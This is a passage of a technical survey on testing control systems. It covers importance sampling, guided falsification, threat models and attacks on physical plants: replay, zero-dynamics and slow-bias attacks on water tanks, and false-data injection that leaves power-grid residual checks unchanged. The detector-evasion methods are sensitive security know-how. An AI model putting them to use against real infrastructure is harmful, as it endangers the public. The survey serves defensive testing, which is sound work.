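*Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that produces many failures, then corrects for having done so. If $q$ makes a sequence 1,000 times as common as it is in use, each failure with that sequence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With $N$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[m(x_i) < 0],$$

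where $p$ is the true distribution and the last factor is 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise.

An estimator is *unbiased* if it is right on average over many repetitions. To check this one, suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many sequences. The average value of the estimate is then

$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)<0] \;=\; \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)<0].$$

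The $q$ cancels, leaving the true probabilities, but only for sequences that $q$ can produce. If a type of failure has probability zero under $q$, the estimate leaves it out, however many runs the tester does.

In the tank example with bell-curve shocks, the chance that the level is more than 9.5 cm too high at the end of a long run is about 17 in a million. Estimating this chance with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 5.8 million ordinary runs. If the tester instead adds the most likely failure sequence to the random shocks, about half the runs fail, and about 470 runs give the same accuracy.

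However, the tank is equally likely to fail by running too low, and with the added upward pushes, that failure happens in fewer than one run in $10^{16}$. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a bell curve gives every sequence a nonzero probability. In practice, the tester will never see a low-side failure and will report half the true failure rate. Corso and colleagues recommend watching for very large values of $p/q$ as a sign of a bad $q$, but that check doesn't help here, because only the unseen low-side failures would produce such values. Pushing up in half the runs and down in the other half fixes the problem, but a tester will do this only after thinking of both directions.

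The ideal $q$ would generate only failing sequences, in their true proportions. Every run would then count for exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would be enough to find it. Building this $q$ requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so testers have to approximate the ideal $q$.

### Guided and random tests compared

Two older studies compare guided tests with random ones, and both report that guided tests find failures with far less testing. Uesato and colleagues worked with the simulated drivers and humanoids described under *Tests under normal operation*. Each run ended in a plain pass or fail, with no measure of how close the agent had come to failing, so the search had little to guide it. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the agent's chance of failure from the starting conditions. The final humanoid agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the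 network learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which had failed often during training. The search then drew many random starting conditions and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.

| Task | Random episodes to find a failure | Guided episodes to find a failure | Random episodes to estimate the rate | Guided episodes to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
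| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the numbers of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time.

On the humanoid, guidance reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of more than 3,000. Random testing took 77 hours on average. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, so the whole procedure was 61 times as fast.

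Estimating the failure rate saves less than finding one failure because the tester has to sample every kind of failure in reasonable numbers. The best $q$ also has to allow for chance events after the start, which the tester doesn't control. If $f(x)$ is the probability of failing from start $x$, Uesato and colleagues show that the best choice is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

A start that leads to failure 4 percent of the time should therefore get twice the boost of one that leads to failure 1 percent of the time.

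The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old weaknesses but introduces a new one, the network's training data contains no examples of it, and the network may rate dangerous starts as safe. The estimated failure rate will then usually be too low. A simpler search, which replayed every start that had caused a failure during training, had a related problem. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle those starts. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside guided ones. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and the random tests can still find a new kind of failure if it's common enough.

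*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a fault-injection tool that guides its search by comparing the free distance around a self-driving car with the distance the car needs to stop. DriveFI looks for moments when the car has more distance than it needs, but a single fault would use up the excess. It predicts the car's position, speed and direction just after each fault with a statistical model of the driving software, which is much faster than simulating the fault.

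Jha and colleagues considered 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or an obstacle vanishing from the software's picture of the road, at each of 2,400 moments in each of three city drives. Their tool, DriveFI, selected 561 of these 295,200 possibilities in under four hours. In simulation, 460 of the 561 led to a hazard, defined as the car coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving its lane. Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks caused no hazards.

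The random injections came from a different set of faults, though. Many of them flipped single bits in graphics processors running another company's driving software, and most of those flips never affected the steering, brakes or throttle. If testers had drawn 5,000 faults at random from the 295,200, they should have found about eight hazards. The random injections therefore probably caused no hazards largely because their faults were milder. Faults injected at random times could also cause hazards when they lasted longer. In one run, the throttle stuck at maximum for 30 camera frames, and the car couldn't stop in time.

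Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, comparing the four hours with the 615 days it would take to simulate every fault in one drive. But simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, which reduces the speed-up to about 250 times, and their model first needed training data from runs with random faults. Of the selected faults, 82 percent were dangerous, but they don't know how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed because they didn't simulate the ones it rejected.

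### Recent competitions and language models

The main public comparison of falsification tools is a yearly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's edition, in which eight tools searched for inputs that would make simulated systems violate their requirements. The systems included a car's automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, and some had neural networks as controllers. The organisers check every reported failure by examining the inputs the teams submit.

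The tools guide their searches in quite different ways. CRLFal, new this year, uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step by how much it contributes to breaking the requirement, so it gets feedback before the run ends. ARIsTEO searches an approximate model for failures, checks each one on the original, and uses any false ones to improve the approximation. ATheNA combines the usual margin with a score written by an engineer. For the car's speed limit, that score favours a high throttle and a low brake. ATheNA's developers worked out these scores by studying each model, so its results partly reflect how well they understood the models.

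The results also depend on how the disturbances can vary over time. One part of the competition lets teams choose this, and another prescribes it, for example by letting the gearbox's inputs jump only once every five seconds. No search can find a failure there that requires faster pedal changes.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares the tools from the 2024 competition. They found violations of most requirements about equally often, but the number of simulations they needed varied considerably. DTFal found violations of the F-16 requirement and one of the fuel-control requirements, which most of the other tools failed to do. A tester whose tool found no violation of the F-16 requirement could easily have taken that as evidence that the aircraft was safe.

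Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the search algorithm with a language model. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs, including when the margin was lowest, and then proposes the next input. They report that it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and that for six of them it typically succeeded on its first attempt.

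A purely numerical search has no information before its first run, while a language model can guess from the words "throttle" and "speed" what will make a car go faster. Full throttle from start to finish breaks the speed limit of 120, so this guess is enough to find a failure. The advantage may shrink for a system with uninformative names or surprising behaviour. Reports on the competition have been online since 2017, so the model's training data may also include these benchmarks. A count of simulations also leaves out the computation needed to run the language model, which matters less the slower the simulator is.

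### Empty searches and false failures

When a search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have missed the failure. Lee and colleagues note that either could be true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near mid-air collision. The space of possible disturbances is usually far too large to cover. The car example has only ten pedal settings, but trying ten values of each would take 10 billion simulations. The limit of 1,500 simulations used with ARIsTEO and ATheNA is barely enough to try two values of each. The $3/n$ rule also can't bound the failure rate when a search finds nothing, because the runs are not independent draws from the operational profile.

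Testers can measure how much of the space of possible disturbances they have covered. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, *dispersion*, which is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested point. For long runs, it can be more practical to measure which states the system reached. Some states may be unreachable under any disturbance, which makes full coverage impossible, so testers can stop when further runs reach few new states. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but a small untested region can still contain a failure. Testers can also plant a known weakness in the system and check that the search finds it. If the search misses it, finding no other failures is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

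Testers also need to check failures found in a simulator, because a search will find errors in the simulator as easily as errors in the controller. In one failure that Lee and colleagues found, it was unclear whether two aircraft could ever have reached their starting positions. Testers should replay important failures in a more detailed simulator or, where it's safe, on real equipment.

Simulators can also leave out the causes of some failures. In Lee and colleagues' simulated encounters, the sensors had no noise and every pilot followed each instruction after a fixed delay, so even a longer search could not have found a collision caused by a noisy reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction.

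## Coordinated attacks

The search programs described in the last section can change anything the testers let them change. A real opponent has to get access first, and often has to stay unnoticed. In January 2000, an attacker got into the controllers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and operated its valves, flooding a park, a river and hotel grounds with a million litres of sewage. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) cite this case and explain why the usual models of disturbance don't fit attackers. Designers normally assume that disturbances stay below a known size or follow a known probability distribution, but an attacker has no reason to respect either assumption.

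Attackers can choose the worst moment, combine several small changes, hide them from the alarms and try something else once they have seen the defence. Random shocks happen at the worst moment, combine or go undetected only by chance, and they never adapt to the defence.

### Writing a threat model

A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker knows, can reach, can change and wants. Teixeira and colleagues describe attackers by what they know about the system beforehand, which signals they can read during the attack, and which signals or parts of the plant they can change. Several well-known attacks differ in these respects as follows.

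| Attack | Knowledge needed | Signals read | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages | None | None | Stops readings or commands from arriving |
| Replay | None for the false readings | The sensors to be falsified later | Those same sensors, and sometimes the plant |
| Slow bias | How the loop and its alarm settle under a constant error | None | Some readings and commands |
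| Zero-dynamics attack | An exact model of the plant | None | The commands to the actuators |
| Covert attack | An exact model of the plant, controller and alarm | All readings and commands | All readings and commands |

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back later. In a *zero-dynamics attack*, which works only on some plants, the attacker sends a sequence of commands that changes the plant's state without changing the sensor readings.

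The attacks in the table are not strictly ordered from weak to strong. A replay attacker has to read the sensors but needs no model of the plant, while a zero-dynamics attacker needs an exact model but no sensor readings. Hiding the plant's design would stop the zero-dynamics attacker but not the replay attacker, and encrypting the sensor readings might do the opposite. A test against one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle the other.

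A usable threat model also needs a goal and an attack budget. For the water tank, it might read: "The opponent knows the tank's equations and can read and overwrite the level sensor, but can't see the valve commands. The opponent can add or remove up to 1 cm of water a minute. The goal is to cause an error above 9.5 cm without triggering an alarm first. The opponent has ten attempts of thirty minutes each."

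Requiring that an attack raise no alarm beforehand rules out some attacks, so the lowest margin that a hidden attack can reach is never below the lowest margin for attacks in general. But operators can only stop an attack they can see, so testers should report both results, along with the time between the alarm and the failure. Many scoring schemes count an alarm as a detection even if it sounds two minutes after the tank overflows, which is too late to help the operator.

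### Grades of coordination

Testers can grade attacks by how many points they touch and how many layers those points belong to.

| Grade | Example in a water plant |
|---|---|
| One point, one layer | One level sensor reads 10 cm too high |
| Several points, one layer | Both level sensors read 10 cm too high, so comparing them reveals nothing |
| One point at each of several layers | Someone opens a drain while a level sensor repeats old readings |
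| Several points at several layers | Someone opens two drains, both sensors repeat old readings and the operator's alarm stays silent |

A higher grade isn't always more harmful. To find out whether coordination increased the damage, testers can add a run to the earlier test for interactions between shocks. This run includes every part of the attack but scrambles the timing. If it does as much damage, the timing added nothing. With the simple tank controller, thirteen minutes of steady pushing raise the level by 13 cm if the sensor is stuck throughout, but only by 7.5 cm if the sensor sticks just after the pushing ends.

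### Four attacks on a laboratory plant

Teixeira and colleagues staged four attacks on a real plant made of four connected water tanks, with two pumps, two sensors and a wireless network. An *anomaly detector* predicted the sensor readings from a model of the plant and compared them with the readings it received. It raised an alarm when the difference, called the *residual*, reached a threshold.

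| Attack | Start | Effect on the tanks | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 90% of messages from both sensors | 100 s | No significant change | None |
| Replay one sensor's readings and steal water from tank 4 | 90 s | Tank 4 emptied by 180 s | None |
| Zero-dynamics attack on both pumps | 30 s | Tank 3 empty at 55 s | Only after tank 3 was empty |
| Slow bias in one pump's commands and one sensor's readings | 70 s | Tank 4 overflowed at 225 s | None |

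The thief in the second attack began replaying old readings ten seconds before opening the tap and kept replaying them for about 100 seconds after closing it, until the tanks had returned to normal. If the replay had stopped when the theft did, the detector would have received true readings from a plant that was still refilling.

In the third attack, the alarm sounded because the attack had stopped working as designed. Once a tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, the plant no longer behaved like the attacker's model. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that powerful pumps make this attack worse because such pumps take longer to reach their limits. The extra capacity that helps a plant survive random shocks also gives this attacker more time.

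The fourth attacker didn't need an exact model. They increased the bias slowly enough that the detector classified it as ordinary error, then removed it after the overflow, so the plant returned to its target.

The first attack did no harm, but that is only weak evidence that the system can withstand blocked messages. The tanks were holding a constant level, so the last reading to arrive was nearly as good as a new one. The attack also blocked each message with the same probability, which makes it closer to a random shock than to a coordinated attack. An attacker who waited for the target level to change might have done more harm.

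Another caveat is that Teixeira and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for illustration. A lower threshold might have caught the slow bias, but with more false alarms. The experiments show that these attacks can work on real equipment, but not how often a well-tuned alarm would miss them.

### Why a test for random errors can miss a chosen one

Power grids provide the clearest example of an attack that no threshold can catch. A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it works out the *state* of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions, from many meters. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, the readings $z$ follow from the state $x$ by

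$$z = Hx + e,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the layout of the grid and $e$ holds the meters' errors. A program finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, and suspects bad readings if the residual $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$ exceeds a threshold.

An invented grid has two unknowns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three meters, which measure $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. If the true values are 10 and 4, the meters read 10, 4 and 6. If the first meter then fails and reads 13, no pair of values fits all three readings exactly. The best fit is 12 and 5, which would give readings of 12, 5 and 7. Each meter is off by 1, so the residual is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

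An attacker who raises both the first and the third meter by 3 produces the readings 13, 4 and 9. These fit the values 13 and 4 perfectly, so the residual is zero. The estimate of $x_1$ is wrong by 3, more than the error from the single broken meter.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. If the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any list of numbers $c$, the best-fit estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

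$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert,$$

exactly what it was before. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual. If the meter errors are independent and follow a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, the chance that they take this form exactly is zero, so a tester who injects random errors will never see the problem in full.

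Power engineers had known for decades that several bad readings can be consistent with one another and make a good meter look faulty, and they had built programs to find such groups. But Liu and colleagues point out that these programs all used the same residual check to detect whether any bad readings were present, so the attack got past them all.

On a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to set one chosen variable to a false value usually needed to control only 10 meters. The attacker had to choose the right 10 and make their errors consistent with one another.

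Such an attack is hard to carry out in practice, for several reasons that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) give in a longer version of the paper. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. Normally only the guarded control centre has this information. Many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong, and the effect of a false estimate depends on how they use it. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, where the attack may have less effect. However, the longer paper also shows that attackers can do more if they also use the small errors that the residual check tolerates. Even an attacker who can't produce an exact match can then introduce some error.

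Later work reduced the need for detailed knowledge of the grid. Liu and colleagues describe a follow-up attack by other researchers that requires less information and falsifies a single power flow in the more accurate nonlinear model. Teixeira had also taken part in experiments on real grid-control software, in which attackers with an imperfect model stayed undetected and made a safe grid appear unsafe.

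Defenders can use the same mathematics to find where the grid is weakest. One line of work computes, for each meter, the smallest number of other meters that an attacker would also have to change to stay hidden. Another option is to protect some meters completely. In the small example, if only the third meter is protected, an attacker can still raise $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, because their difference stays the same. Protecting the first meter as well rules out hidden attacks. In general, the protected meters have to determine the whole state on their own, so there must be at least as many of them as there are unknowns. For the test grid, that means a minimum of about 300 of the 1,122 meters. Protecting fewer can still make an attack harder, but some false states won't show up in the residual.

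### How much redundancy is enough

A common defence against random faults is to install spare copies and let them vote. With $2f+1$ copies, up to $f$ can be wrong and the correct ones still have a majority. Three sensors are enough to mask one false reading, and five are enough for two. This only works if the attacker can't corrupt the *voter*, the part that counts the votes.

Spare copies help less when one cause can disable several of them, as with the two monitoring tools that shared a network. If three sensors run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can corrupt all three with little extra effort.

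Some systems have no trusted voter, so several controllers have to agree by exchanging messages. A faulty controller can then send different answers to different controllers, which a faulty sensor feeding a single voter can't do. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that if the messages are unsigned, agreement despite $f$ faulty participants requires at least $3f+1$ participants in total. They described the problem using generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan of attack.

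A system of three controllers with one traitor shows why $2f+1$ is too few. Controller A tells B to open its valve, but C tells B that A's order was to close it. Either C is lying, or A gave two different orders. B sees the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, B must follow A's order and open its valve, so B must also open it if A is the traitor. But in that case C, by the same reasoning, follows the order A gave it and closes its valve, so the two honest controllers do opposite things.

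A fourth controller, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A ordered, and each follows the majority. If one of them lies, the other two still each have two true reports out of three. If A is the traitor, B, C and D compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures also help, because C could no longer invent an order from A.

### Recovering the state from partly false readings

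Voting needs several sensors that measure the same thing, but a plant's sensors often measure different things. The plant's physics still makes some checking possible, because a false reading eventually conflicts with the other sensors' readings. Fawzi and colleagues worked out how many corrupted sensors a linear plant can tolerate. They assume that the attacker can make those sensors report anything, and that the set of corrupted sensors is unknown but fixed.

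An operator can recover the plant's initial state with up to $q$ corrupted sensors only if, for every pair of different initial states, more than $2q$ sensors would have different true readings at some point during the observation. If only $2q$ sensors could tell two states apart, an attacker with $q$ of them could make their readings match the wrong state while the other $q$ matched the right one, and the operator couldn't tell which state was correct.

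The attacker must therefore hold fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also show that this is enough for almost all plants, so five sensors tolerate two false ones. Here "almost all" means that if someone picked the numbers describing the plant at random, exceptions would have probability zero. Real plants aren't random, so they can be exceptions. Suppose that a site has two separate tanks, with three sensors on the first and two on the second. A difference in the second tank shows up on only two sensors, so the site can't be sure of tolerating even one false sensor. If the second tank drains into the first, a difference there eventually reaches all five sensors. But a difference in the first tank alone still shows up on only three, so the site tolerates one false sensor instead of two.

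Engineers therefore need to check their own plant, which is hard because the obvious method examines every subset of the sensors, about a million subsets for 20 sensors and $10^{15}$ for 50. Fawzi and colleagues cite evidence that a much faster method is unlikely to exist. They also propose using a local control loop with its own trustworthy sensors, which can often change how the plant moves so that the remote monitoring system tolerates the maximum number of false sensors.

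Noise makes recovery harder. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) considers three sensors measuring the same quantity, one of them under attack. Without noise, the two unattacked sensors agree exactly, so the third is easy to spot. Noise makes all three differ, and an attacker can keep the false readings within the usual scatter. The paper shows that an operator can still find two sensors reliable enough to use, although one of them may be under attack.

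Attacks that involve actuators as well as sensors are harder still to defend against. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) notes that the number of filters needed to cover every possible set of attacked points can grow exponentially with the number of points attacked. With 20 sensors and actuators in total, there are 1,140 ways to choose three and 38,760 ways to choose six. Estimating the state also can't by itself ensure that the actuators carry out their commands, as *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) points out.

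### A graded set of attacks: SWaT

SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. It purifies water in six stages. Its best-known data set contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second over eleven days of continuous operation, seven normal and four with attacks. Researchers typically train a detector on the normal days and test it on the days with attacks.

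The attacks fall into four groups, according to how many stages and points they target. A "stage" here is a step in the treatment process, so an attack on two stages may still involve only one layer of the control loop.

| Type of attack | Number |
|---|---|
| One stage, one point | 26 |
| One stage, several points | 4 |
| Several stages, one point in each | 2 |
| Several stages, several points | 4 |

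That makes 36. The published list of attacks goes up to 41, because five of them had no physical effect on the plant.

This is a good design because the plant is real, the baseline is long and the grades allow separate results for simple and coordinated attacks. But only ten of the 36 attacks involve more than one point, while the 51 sensors and actuators can be combined into 1,275 pairs and 20,825 groups of three. A detector could miss every coordinated attack and still find 72 percent of the attacks. Even if the four attacks in the last row were a random sample of their kind, a detector that caught all four could still miss about half of such attacks in practice.

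Another weakness is that all the normal days used for training came before the attacks, so a detector may raise an alarm because a sensor has drifted or the operators have changed a setting. Testers can't easily distinguish these changes from the effects of an attack without normal days both before and after the attacks. The attacks also differ greatly in length, so results depend on whether the score counts seconds, which gives most weight to the longest attacks, or counts attacks, which weights them all equally.

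The data are also a recording, so, like the forecasting tests with corrupted sensor data, they can't test a controller.

### Eight scripted attacks on a robot: RobResilience

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested how a robot responds after an attack has been detected. Their simulated household robot drives to a table or fetches a bottle while an attacker stops, slows or otherwise disturbs its wheels, arms and grippers. At each step, a program checks whether the attack has reached a device that the task requires and whether a performance score has fallen below its threshold. If either has happened, the program checks whether a repair can fix the problem. If no repair will work, the robot halts.

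The score depends on the number of compromised devices:

$$\psi = e^{-(\alpha_{\text{crit}} k_{\text{crit}} + \alpha_{\text{base}} k_{\text{base}})}.$$

$k_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of essential devices under attack, and $k_{\text{base}}$ is the number of other devices under attack. The score starts at 1 and falls with every device the attacker takes over, and the two $\alpha$ values set how much each one lowers it.

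| Scenario | Devices attacked | Essential device hit | Repair available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms | No | Not needed | Completed |
| 2a | Both arms | No | No | Halted |
| 2b | Both arms | No | Yes | Completed |
| 3a | Left wheels | Yes | No | Halted |
| 3b | All wheels, arms and grippers | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 3c | Left wheels | Yes | No | Halted |
| 4a | Left wheels and left arm | Yes | No | Halted |
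| 4b | Left wheels and left arm | Yes | Yes | Completed |

Scenario 2a shows how harmless-looking parts of an attack can add up. With $\alpha_{\text{base}} = 0.2$, losing one arm lowers the score to 0.82, still above the threshold of 0.72. Losing the second lowers it to 0.67, and the robot halts.

However, the robot's task in that scenario was to drive to a goal, which it can do without arms. In scenario 1, the same attack on the arms left the score at about 0.93, and the robot finished. The results differed because Imrell and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ to 0.04 in one run and 0.2 in the other. The combined effect therefore comes from their choice of $\alpha_{\text{base}}$, and the experiment doesn't show that losing two arms harms a driving robot.

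The results also contain some contradictions. In scenario 3b, the robot "halted" according to the summary table but finished its task according to the text. The paper's list of settings gives scenario 1 the higher value of $\alpha_{\text{base}}$, at which the robot would have halted.

The design is a mild test of security. The program detected every attack with certainty, every repair worked completely, and each attack was a labelled message with preset effects, not a real break-in. The attacker knew which devices the robot had but not which ones were essential, and could not interfere with the detector. All the attacked devices were actuators, so no scenario combined attacks on sensors and actuators, such as a false camera image with a disabled wheel. Imrell and colleagues set out to check that their program follows its own definitions, and the scenarios suit that purpose.

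Halting the robot may prevent a collision, but it can also serve the attacker, because the threat model lists task failure among the attacker's aims. An attacker who only wanted to stop the robot would have succeeded in at least four of the eight scenarios.

### Opponents who adapt

The attacks in SWaT and RobResilience were fixed in advance. A designer can study them before building a new defence, and even if the designer doesn't, none of the attacks was designed against that defence. The lowest margin over a fixed list of attacks is at least as high as the lowest margin over everything the opponent may do, and may be much higher. Tuning the defence against the list widens the gap because it raises the margins for the listed attacks.

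In the water tank example, an alarm that checks only the level misses the earlier attack, which combines a steady push with a stuck sensor. A detector that predicts each reading from the tank's equations would also miss it. When the sensor reads zero, the controller does nothing, so the model predicts another zero, which matches the stuck sensor's next reading.

Real readings vary because everyday disturbances shift the level by up to 0.1 cm a minute, so the designer adds an alarm for readings that are suspiciously steady. The alarm catches the stuck sensor but not an opponent who replays an hour of normal readings.

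Next, the designer has the controller nudge the level up or down by 0.15 cm every minute, with the direction set by a secret coin toss, and checks that the readings respond. A replayed reading reflects an old nudge. Half the time the old nudge and the new one point in opposite directions, and the reading is off by at least 0.2 cm, more than everyday disturbances can cause. The tank takes about ten minutes to overflow, and the chance that the replay goes undetected for that long is 1 in 1,024. The nudges also make the level less steady, raising the largest everyday error from 1 cm to 2.5 cm.

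A tester whose fixed list includes the stuck sensor and the replay would now report that the tank detects practically every attack. But an opponent who can also read the valve commands and knows the tank's equations can calculate the readings an uncompromised sensor would have given, send those instead, and escape detection every time. The tank is the same in both cases, and only the attacker's access differs.

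The grid attack followed the same pattern. The residual check was a reasonable defence against broken meters, even several at once, but it failed against people who used its formula to find errors it couldn't detect.

In a fairer test, the designers first freeze the defence, then give its full design to people who didn't build it and let them develop new attacks within the budget. These attackers can use the search programs described earlier, but they should also be free to look for weaknesses in the threat model, such as an unlisted maintenance port. If the designers repair a weakness, the attackers need a new round against the repaired version, because the repair may have created another weakness. Attacks from earlier rounds are still worth repeating to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

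Testers should consider the number of attempts as carefully as the attackers' skill. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time, depending on conditions the attacker can't control. In a test of ten attempts, all ten will fail about 90 percent of the time. But an opponent who can try 300 times without consequences has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm and ends the attacker's access, ten attempts may be more than a real attacker would get.

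A pass therefore means that a particular opponent, with particular access, budget and effort, did not succeed. For the tank, a proper statement might be: "Two engineers with the complete design spent four weeks and 200 attempts trying to cause an undetected overflow, and failed. They could overwrite the level sensor but could not read the valve commands." A buyer whose valve commands travel over an open wireless link can then see that the result doesn't apply, because an attacker could read those commands.

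## Whether passing one category predicts passing another

Testing in all three categories is expensive, so a buyer often sees results from only one. The buyer then has to ask whether a system that passes in that category is likely to pass in another and, if not, whether the system that does better than a rival in one test will at least do better in the other.

### From random shocks to attacks

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated a network of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links in which most nodes have few links and a few *hubs* have very many. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random didn't change that length, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent at random also had no effect,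 while removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the path length.

Random removal rarely hits the hubs. In an example network with 130 nodes, five hubs link directly to more than 60 percent of the network. Someone who removes five nodes at random has one chance in 286 million of picking all five.

Albert and colleagues also tested a network in which all nodes have roughly the same number of links. Random and targeted removal did about equal damage to it, so a random test would have predicted the result of the attack quite well. When the two tests give different results, it is because a few parts matter far more than the rest.

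Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the real Internet has no such hubs at its centre. They compared small model networks with the same distribution of links per node but different wiring. One network had its hubs in the middle and broke down when they deleted those hubs. In another, modelled on the backbone of an American academic network, the nodes with many links sat at the edge, where losing one cut off only a few slow users. This second network kept working well even after they deleted its most important routers, and when intact it carried more than 100 times as much traffic as the first.

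According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet is vulnerable to parts that keep running but misbehave. It can route traffic around a router that stops working, but worms and denial-of-service attacks exploit its own mechanisms. A tester who only deletes nodes, whether randomly or selectively, will miss this weakness.

The reply concerns physical routers, while the map that Albert and colleagues used shows links between separately managed networks. It therefore refutes only the conclusion that losing a few hubs would break up the physical Internet, not their measured path lengths. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* later simulated attacks on three maps of links between such networks, and also found that the number of links per node isn't enough to determine how robust a network is.

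These studies treat a network mostly as a fixed map. For controllers that act in a loop, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, compared random disturbances with ones found by search. They took 20 learned controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, shifted the state slightly during a safe run, and recorded how often the controller then violated a safety requirement. The search found more violations than random shifts for all 20, but the difference varied widely. The violation rate rose from 0.01 percent with random shifts to 2.6 percent with search for an F-16 controller, but only from 1.71 to 1.97 percent for one controller of a hopping robot.

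Their figures also show whether the controllers rank the same from one test category to another. The table lists the controllers for two of the robots by learning method.

| Robot | Learning method | Violations, random shifts | Violations, searched shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 0.41% | 5.27% |
| Hopper | A2C | 1.29% | 2.18% |
| Hopper | TRPO | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| Ant | A2C | 0.17% | 1.26% |
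| Ant | DDPG | 0.42% | 4.43% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.47% | 11.78% |
| Ant | SAC | 2.82% | 14.83% |
| Ant | TD3 | 5.79% | 12.79% |

For the four-legged "ant", the controllers rank in almost the same order in both tests. For the hopper, the order is exactly reversed, so the controller with the fewest random failures did worst against the search. With three and five controllers, neither pattern is strong evidence. The percentage for searched shifts also depends on how the search distributed its attempts, so it isn't a pure measure of the worst case.

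The gap between random and deliberate disruptions may grow with the size of the problem. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an opponent takes away some of the moves available to a game-playing program. Deliberately chosen removals had 2.2 times the effect of random ones in a simplified poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in a version with 5,531 states.

### The four-legged robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest comparisons, made on a walking robot. The results are a few years old and don't describe today's robots, but the design is still instructive.

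The first experiment simulated a robot with a very simple controller and pushes of up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. In four standard tests with random pushes, the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning to choose the pushes made it fall every time.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the opponent could change its push whenever the controller acted, while the random pushes stayed constant, changed every two seconds or lasted a fifth of a second. But in a related experiment, the opponent acted only five times a second and still brought the robot down in 1.4 seconds on average. In that experiment it could also change the robot's steering commands. Shi and colleagues gave the same task to 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had a joystick and five minutes, and only three succeeded. A short test by human attackers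 may therefore be a poor guide to what a trained opponent can do.

Training with random pushes of up to 100 newtons helped a controller resist learned attacks. The attacks still succeeded, but they needed more force than against a controller trained without the pushes. Further training against the learned attacks raised the necessary force again. So tolerance of random pushes and of learned attacks improved together, although the first didn't guarantee the second.

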